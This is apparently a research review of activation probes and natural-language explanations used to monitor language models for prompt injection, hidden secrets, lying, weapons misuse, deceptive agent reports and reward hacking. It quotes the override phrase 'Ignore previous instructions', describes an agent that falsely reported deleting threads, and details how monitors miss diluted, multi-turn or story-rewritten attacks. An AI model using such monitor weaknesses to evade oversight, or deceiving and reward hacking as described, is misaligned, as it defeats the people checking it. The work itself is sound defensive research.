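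DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged whether each explanation was about the threat. It read the explanation without the transcript and answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether the explanation indicated that the model was lying or concealing something. No second judge or human reader checked these labels.

An explanation can be about the threat without being correct. Tensor Trust prompts tell the model to protect an access code, so an explanation that describes the model protecting the code could already be marked "yes". Explanations of activations in the user's message were 11 to 25 percentage points less likely to count as relevant when the attack had succeeded. The high share for Tensor Trust is therefore almost no evidence of whether the method detects attacks.

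OpenPromptInjection allows a fairer comparison, because the hidden instruction and the harmless data are in the same message. Inside the injected text, 22% to 34% of explanations mentioned an embedded instruction, compared with 0.4% to 1.7% outside it, a 13- to 66-fold difference. Most explanations inside the injected text therefore still did not mention one. Mentions were most common when the attacker wrote something like "Ignore previous instructions", which a simple text filter could probably also catch.

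The taboo models are a stricter test, since the text almost never contains the answer. Each model had learned to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without saying it, and the secret word appeared in only 3 of 384 transcripts. Explanations named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. When models with different secrets were given the same text, explanations named the model's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%, so the verbalizers must have got the word from the activations. The verbalizers had never been trained on these fine-tuned copies, which is useful for auditors who can't train a new verbalizer for each model.

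The studies differ on where a secret word is easiest to read. In Llama, Torrielli and colleagues found it at 21% of positions in the user's message and 15% in the reply. In Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing found it far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found it most often in the template and system prompt before the user's message, and least often in the assistant's turn.

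The methods probably account for much of this. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used neutral prompts, which did little to make the model retrieve its secret before replying. They also subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and explained the difference. Tokens before the user's message can't reveal a harmful request, but fine-tuning can still change how the model represents them, so they may be among the best positions for detecting a tampered model.

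### Chat structure and a limited budget

Torrielli and colleagues then tried to predict which positions would have relevant explanations before generating any. They tested 13 signals from the model's computation, such as its uncertainty about the next token, its attention patterns and the size of its activations. They compared these with a simple classifier that used only who was speaking, whether the token belonged to the chat template, and how far into the text it came.

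The classifier had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.94 and beat the best single signal in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. It lost narrowly in the other two, which were the Gemma models on Tensor Trust. Pairs of signals did better than single signals, but the classifier still usually beat them with eight explanations per transcript. Across the ten combinations where relevant explanations were uncommon, 49% of the classifier's choices were relevant, compared with 39% for the best pairs and 19% for random choice.

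Chat structure works well here because each dataset puts its threat in a fixed part of the conversation, which the classifier can learn from labelled examples. The signals mean different things for different threats. Low uncertainty pointed to injected instructions, because they are fluent and easy to predict, whereas high uncertainty pointed to a concealed word. Signals based on activation size often picked out the opening token or a delimiter with massive activations, where the explanation contained nothing about the threat. In seven of the ten combinations, the best signal's top-ranked position was irrelevant in every transcript.

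This advantage may disappear if the layout changes. A classifier that has learned to rely on the user's message could miss an instruction hidden in a web page that an agent opens later.

The researchers next limited themselves to explaining 5% of positions. Median transcript lengths in the four datasets ranged from 74 to 264 tokens, so this meant roughly 4 to 13 explanations for a typical transcript. An audit succeeded if at least one explanation was about the threat. The table gives success as a share of what explaining every position would achieve.

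| Dataset | Random 5% | 5% chosen by chat structure | Chosen by chat structure, at least three relevant explanations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 76.1% | 99.5% | 78.5% |
| Taboo models | 59.4% | 95.8% | 56.8% |
| Tensor Trust | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Choosing positions well saves most of the computation on two of the datasets but doesn't help on Tensor Trust. The last column matters because explanations can contain invented details, and an auditor who wants several explanations to agree before trusting them would need to generate more of them. The measure also counts an explanation that wrongly suggests an attack as a success.

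On Liars' Bench, reading 5% of positions kept only 81.3% of the success. Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to evidence spread over the whole conversation. Whether a reply is a lie can depend on the system prompt, earlier turns and the answer itself, and no single position necessarily contains all of that. Relevant explanations were also rare, making up only about 4% of the total even at the turn boundary.

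Many of the relevant explanations may not have described a lie. In Llama, about two-thirds came from the system message, mostly in conversations where that message told the model to lie. A verbalizer that describes such an instruction is useful, but the auditor could have read it directly. A model that lies without being told to would be a harder test.

All these results come from one layer per model and from fairly short transcripts. The choice of layer could matter a great deal. For six secret words, Bazzani and Mossing recovered the word more reliably from an earlier layer than from the one their verbalizer was trained on. An autoencoder that received 28 layers at once did better on the same words.

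### Giving the explainer several positions

If evidence is spread across positions, a verbalizer might do better with more than one of them. Bazzani and Mossing tried this in three ways. One version received the current activation and an attention-pooled summary of all earlier ones. It was better at identifying the period in which a text was written and about the same on the other tests.

Another version received 12 consecutive activations. It showed the same improvement but quoted much more of the text, repeating 11.2 tokens in a row on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. Quoting is an easy way to earn the reward. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for this autoencoder. Much of the autoencoder's score could therefore come from copying, which gives an auditor no new information.

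The remaining approach averages the activations over a window of $w$ positions and explains the average, so that fewer explanations cover a transcript. If a feature has strength $a$ at $s$ neighbouring positions and is absent elsewhere, a window centred on them contains it with strength

$$a \cdot \frac{\min(s, w)}{w}$$

Averaging activations over a window of $w$ tokens weakens a feature present at only one position as soon as $w$ exceeds 1, but a feature present at 20 consecutive positions keeps its full strength up to $w = 20$. Details that vary from token to token average out.

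Both effects appeared in the experiments. The secret word could be recovered mostly at the start of the assistant's turn, and recovery fell steadily as the window widened. When Qwen3-8B had to look something up with a broken tool and silently made up the result, explanations were about equally likely to reveal this anywhere in the made-up passage, so wider windows helped until they extended beyond it. Training on averaged activations made wide windows work better for secret words, but an auditor who doesn't know how long a passage to expect would still have to try several widths.

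### Averaging a whole turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the activations over a whole turn and train a sparse autoencoder on the average alone, rather than explaining every position. With 128 active features per activation, a 250-token turn produces 32,000 feature readings when each token is encoded separately, but only 128 after averaging.

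The researchers compare averaging over a turn to a filter that keeps slow changes in a signal and removes fast ones. Topic and tone persist across a turn, while word choice and grammar change at every token. In one example, Qwen2.5 7B wrongly says that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The ordinary autoencoder found features for digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged one found a feature for incorrect answers to such puzzles, which is what an auditor would want to know. The researchers picked this example by hand to show the contrast.

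Their larger tests measured the benefits and drawbacks of averaging. A judge saw the features of one turn and had to pick that turn out of ten.

| Test | Turn-averaged features | Ordinary features, highest value in the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the right turn out of ten | 73.9% | 95.0% |
| Gives the more complete description of the turn | 79.7% | 20.3% |

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a short account of the same work, reports 77% for the second test and describes its results as preliminary. Averaging captures the general character of a turn but loses the details that distinguish it from other turns. The completeness measure also favours averaging by design, because the judge compared the features with a summary of the whole turn.

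The loss of detail also shows in reconstruction. The turn-averaged autoencoder's error on individual tokens was 1.8 times the size of the signal, so returning zeros would have been more accurate. Its error on averages was only 0.097, and it still identified sensible topics in documents about 150 times as long as its training examples.

Der and colleagues also traced a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused, then complied, then produced repetitive nonsense. Tracing back through turn-averaged features led to a feature for jailbreak prompts and from there to earlier turns about nuclear weapons, while tracing through ordinary features led to chemical names and a data format. This is one conversation, but it suggests that averages can help explain slow changes that aren't visible at any single token.

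They acknowledge that averaging gives every position equal weight, although models may concentrate information at full stops or at the last token of a name.

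## Monitors for long conversations and what partial reading misses

Averaging over a whole turn captures its general character, but a misuse monitor often has to find one short request in a very long conversation. It also has to use a threshold its developer chose before seeing that conversation. Google and Anthropic have both built activation probes for this purpose, and much of the design work went into combining scores from many positions.

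### How length changes a score

Suppose a probe gives 50 tokens in a 10,000-token conversation a score of 1 and all the others 0. Mean pooling returns 0.005 and max pooling returns 1. If the 50 tokens are next to each other, the highest average over any 10 consecutive tokens is also 1. If they occur once every 200 tokens, the highest average is 0.1.

A mean of 0.005 would be enough for detection if harmless text always scored exactly 0, but scores fluctuate. If token scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, their mean over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.005$, as large as the signal. The means of real conversations probably vary more than that, because topic and style shift many scores in the same direction.

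Attention pooling can also dilute a signal, because the weights across all positions sum to 1. In the earlier example, one token scored 10 and had a $q^\top x_j$ of 4, and attention pooling returned 7.7 over 17 positions. The same token gives 0.5 over 1,000 positions and 0.05 over 10,000. For the token to keep half the weight among $n$ positions, its $q^\top x_j$ must exceed the others' by $\ln(n-1)$, which is 2.8 for 17 positions and 13.7 for 900,000. Training a probe on short texts does little to produce such a large difference.

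Max pooling avoids dilution, but every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token exceeds the threshold with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm over $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose a monitor flags a text if any token scores above a threshold, and each harmless token independently has a probability $p$ of doing so. With $p$ at 1 in 100,000, the monitor would wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts of 1,000 tokens, 9.5% of those of 10,000 and 63% of those of 100,000. To keep this rate constant in a text 100 times as long, $p$ has to be about 100 times smaller. If scores followed a normal distribution, this would mean raising the threshold from 4.3 to 5.2 standard deviations. Real scores may have more extreme values, for instance where a harmless text names a toxin, and the threshold might then have to be so high that the monitor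 misses real attacks.

### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read every token of the prompt at one layer, halfway through the model. A small neural network first converts each activation $x_j$ into a shorter vector $y_j$. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts but tested them on both short and long ones. They made the long prompts by combining a request with large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

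One of their designs, MultiMax, has several heads, each with its own scoring vector $v_h$. It takes the highest-scoring token for each head and adds up the results:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j\, v_h^\top y_j$$

Another design computes an attention-weighted average within each window of $w = 10$ tokens and keeps the highest one. For one head, this is

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j\, v^\top y_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t\, \bar v_t$$

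where $\alpha_j$ is proportional to $\exp(q^\top y_j)$. Only ten tokens compete for weight in each window, so a longer prompt no longer dilutes the score. The token that scored 10 in the example above would give a window score of 8.6 in a prompt of any length.

For each design, Kramár and colleagues trained 100 versions and kept the one that did best on validation data. They used the same data to choose a threshold, weighting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The table gives the resulting error rates, and its last row shows Gemini 2.5 Flash itself used as a classifier.

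| Detector | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention pooling | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention pooling, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
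| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Rolling windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

On long prompts, mean pooling missed nearly every attack, while attention pooling missed 87.9% and raised no false alarms. The paper says that softmax weighting triggers too often on long inputs, but here it triggered too rarely, as we would expect if the other tokens diluted the attack's signal.

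With 20 heads, MultiMax caught every long attack, but its false-alarm rate rose from 1.1% on short prompts to 82.1% on long ones. The false-alarm formula would give that increase if long prompts had about 150 times as many independent chances of a false alarm.

Rolling windows kept both misses and false alarms low on long prompts without any long training examples. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, largely because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory. All the harmless long prompts contained code, so the false-alarm rate could differ for long chats or legal documents.

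The rolling-window probe still missed 26.3% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42.5% of those that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5% and 20.7%, respectively. The probe read every token, so skipped text can't explain its misses. Its training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, which may explain some of the misses.

Google has deployed probes against cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment, but they don't name the design Google uses. They chose the rolling-window probe for their own further tests, where it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model classifier. Sending the most uncertain 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either detector alone, though the error bars are wide.

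### Scoring a reply as the model writes it

The Gemini probes check prompts. A monitor that checks replies has to decide before the text is complete, because the user is already reading it. Anthropic built such a monitor to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Its linear probe uses activations from every layer. During training, it averages the token scores $z$ over the latest 16 tokens:

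$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

The training labels mark only whether a whole exchange is harmful, but many harmful exchanges begin innocently. Ordinary training would push the probe to score those openings as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each position in proportion to $\exp(\bar z_t)$, so positions that the probe already scores as harmless hardly count. The same weighting heavily penalises a single confident false alarm in a harmless exchange, which matters because one flag stops the reply.

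Averaging and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that got past the probe, and using both reduced it most. A window of about 16 tokens did better than no averaging or a much longer window. In use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, so it only has to store one number between tokens.

Reading every position with a probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

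In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, the probe served as a first filter. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the two scores combined marked 0.05% of traffic for refusal, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges. Refusing everything the probe flagged would have been far too strict, but a high flag rate is acceptable when each flag only triggers a closer check. Some of the refusals were presumably correct, so the false-alarm rate was below 0.05% of traffic.

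Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the full system and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. This is strong evidence that the full system resists attacks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the 16-token window. The separate tests of the probe cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so they don't show how it would perform on texts as long as those in the Gemini study.

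### Asking several windows to agree

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that these probes still depend too much on a few high scores. A microbiologist and an attacker may use the same technical terms, and a cluster of those terms can trigger a false alarm. Their method averages the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows:

$$z_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t \in \mathcal T_8} \bar z_t$$

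Here $\mathcal T_8$ contains the end positions of those eight windows. Training also penalises harmless examples whose suspicious windows have widely varying scores. He et al. don't apply this penalty to harmful examples, because a real attack can contain a request in one place and further details in another.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their method detected 35.55% more attacks than strong baselines that also score text as it arrives. AUROC rose by less than 0.01, however, because the baseline was already at 0.974. The method closed 31.2% of the remaining gap to 1, which gives about 0.982.

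All eight windows can come from the same part of the text, because the windows in He and colleagues' method overlap and one extreme token raises 16 of them. The variance penalty may help, but its measured effect was small. On chemistry requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-alarm rates was 78.9% with Anthropic's method, 81.0% with the top eight windows, and 81.7% with the penalty added. Scores for the new method varied by more than two points between training runs, though the differences were in the same direction for Qwen3 and Gemma 2.

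The method still raises false alarms in long expert conversations, where many windows can contain technical terms for innocent reasons. It also had no clear advantage on general high-stakes conversations, where it trailed the best alternative by up to 1.4 points. Those conversations averaged about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the weapons data.

### Many misses behind a high AUROC

The gap between AUROC and performance at a strict limit is wider for detecting dishonest agents. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday tasks, such as clearing an inbox, under pressures that made an honest report awkward. One agent ran out of queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. A language model labelled each run by comparing the agent's reports with a record of its actions.

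Zhang and colleagues then ran the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. The probes scored each token of the agent's own text, and the highest score was used for the whole run. The table shows results on runs by Gemini agents, with each threshold set by the share of neutral turns it flags.

| What the probes detect | AUROC | Detected at 1% | Detected at 2% | Detected at 5% |
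|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit false claims | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| False claims, concealment or evasion | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

At the 1% false-positive limit, the false-claims probe missed 30 of 37 deceptive runs despite an AUROC of 0.979. This can happen when a few harmless cases score higher than most harmful ones. Suppose 2% of harmless cases score above 80% of the harmful ones but below the rest, and all other harmless cases score below every harmful one. The AUROC is then $1 - 0.02 \times 0.8 = 0.984$. But a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless cases must fall among that 2%, so it detects only 20% of the harmful ones.

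The 1% limit on false alarms is also less strict than it looks, because it applies to each turn while the detection rate applies to each run, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest 16-turn runs, and a 5% rate would flag 56%. The real figures may be lower because false alarms probably cluster in particular runs. A developer who has to investigate every flagged run should still set the limit per run.

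There are only 37 examples of false claims, so the result of a single run shifts the detection rate by 2.7 points. The probes also read GLM's activations rather than those of the agent that wrote the report, so the experiment doesn't show how much a probe on the agent itself would miss.

### Reading a few positions

A linear probe can score every token, but generating a written explanation for each one takes too much compute. Even the short explanations from the verbalizers that Torrielli and colleagues used take about 130 tokens per activation.

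In *Eliciting Hidden Knowledge from Monitors with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bowkis and Africa (2026) looked for reward hacking, in which an agent passes a test without doing the intended work. They had a monitor model process each agent's transcript and explained the monitor's activations at eight evenly spaced positions.

Suppose the only revealing passage is 12 tokens long in a transcript of 1,000. The chance that at least one of eight random positions falls inside it is

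$$1 - \frac{\binom{988}{8}}{\binom{1000}{8}} \approx 9\%$$

Even spacing barely helps with only eight positions. They are 125 tokens apart, so the chance that one lands in a randomly placed 12-token passage is $12/125 = 9.6\%$. In a 10,000-token transcript, the chance is about 1% whether the positions are evenly spaced or random. Even spacing helps more when there are more positions. In the 1,000-token transcript, 83 evenly spaced positions are certain to hit the passage, while 174 random ones have only a 90% chance.

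A hit also doesn't always produce a useful explanation. Only 22% to 34% of hits did for the injected instructions that Torrielli and colleagues studied. At that rate, the overall chance of success with eight random positions falls to 2% or 3%. However, models often carry information forward to later tokens, so an auditor may find it outside the original passage.

Bowkis and Africa found that explanations at evenly spaced positions mostly described the local text, such as command-line output or a file path. In one example, the explanations were nearly identical for an agent that cheated and an agent that solved the same task honestly. On one dataset, a classifier trained on the explanations still detected cheating that the monitor's stated verdict missed. On the others, the explanations did no better than the verdict.

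Bowkis and Africa then asked the monitor whether the agent had cheated and explained the activation at its yes-or-no answer. This worked better on two of the three groups of transcripts and about equally well on the third, and it required explaining fewer positions. A probe at the answer did even better overall. Choosing positions by the monitor's attention didn't improve on even spacing. A follow-up question helps only if the auditor already knows what to ask, so for longer transcripts an auditor could combine it with the structure-based selection that kept most of the audit success at a 5% budget.

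### Where information can be lost

Partial reading can miss information in several ways, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Limit of coverage | Measured or inferred | Cost of wider coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant tokens are outside the mask | Measured for detectors that read text, inferred for activation probes | Little computation for a linear probe, but more chances of a false alarm |
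| A short signal is diluted in a long text | Measured for the Gemini probes | More false alarms with max pooling, or much more expensive training |
| The monitor samples too few positions | Measured for written explanations | About 130 generated tokens per extra position |
| The concept is readable at another position | Measured for harmful requests and errors in long answers | A larger probe, an extra question or a later decision |
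| The probe never trained on template or filler tokens | Inferred for harmful content on those tokens | New labelled examples, which may be hard to obtain |

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives an example of how much a restrictive mask can weaken detection. Its detector converts an agent's whole transcript into a vector and classifies that vector. When the researchers removed everything except tool calls and terminal output, AUROC fell from 0.947 to 0.621, and the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 83.0% to 8.5%. The loss depends on the detector, since another method in the same comparison reached an AUROC of 0.917 on the reduced transcripts.

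Masking tokens from an activation probe probably loses less information than deleting the same text from a text detector's input. If a probe skips the prompt but reads the reply, attention may already have carried the relevant information into the reply's activations. The probes in *AgentDecept* depend on this, because they skip the tool outputs that would show a report to be false. Nobody has measured how many of their misses result from skipping those outputs.

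Some direct evidence suggests that monitors should read prompts and replies together. Cunningham and colleagues compared a system that checked them separately with a text classifier that read each reply in the context of its prompt. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the first system and 2 in 226,000 against the second, which is about half as many per attempt. The second system cost 50% more to run and used a larger model to check replies, so context may not explain all of the improvement.

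Reading more token positions doesn't help much if the probe can't learn which ones matter. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) trained probes on every token and layer of Llama 3.2 3B to detect harmful content. They scored the probes by F1, which is high only if a probe finds most harmful cases and raises few false alarms.

| What the detector reads | F1 on the WildGuardMix benchmark | Added parameters |
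|---|---|---|
| The model's scores for its first reply token | 83.8 | 130,000 |
| All tokens and layers, fixed pooling | 82.8 | 3,000 |
| All tokens and layers, one learned weight for each | 86.0 | 100,000 |
| All tokens and layers, self-attention | 88.6 | 35 million |

With fixed pooling, reading every token position did slightly worse than reading only the first reply token's scores. Learned weights made the extra positions useful, and self-attention did best. But self-attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. The attention probes that Kramár and colleagues tested avoid this by using a fixed query, which lets the system update a running total as each token arrives.

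The risk from template and filler tokens is the least certain. Large models can use filler tokens for computation, and a probe trained only on ordinary words may not detect the result. Sadeghi and Becker showed that a direction fitted at the last token can work badly at other positions, but they didn't test filler tokens or harmful requests.

Some probes transfer to unfamiliar text. He et al. fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to read several simple ciphers and then applied a probe trained on plain text. Without retraining, the probe detected harmful enciphered requests with an AUROC of about 0.99, against 0.999 on plain text. Filler text could be harder for a probe to classify because it contains no request.

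Developers could test part of this with little effort by adding filler after known harmful and harmless requests and checking whether their probe still separates the two at the filler positions. If it doesn't, they can add those examples to its training data.
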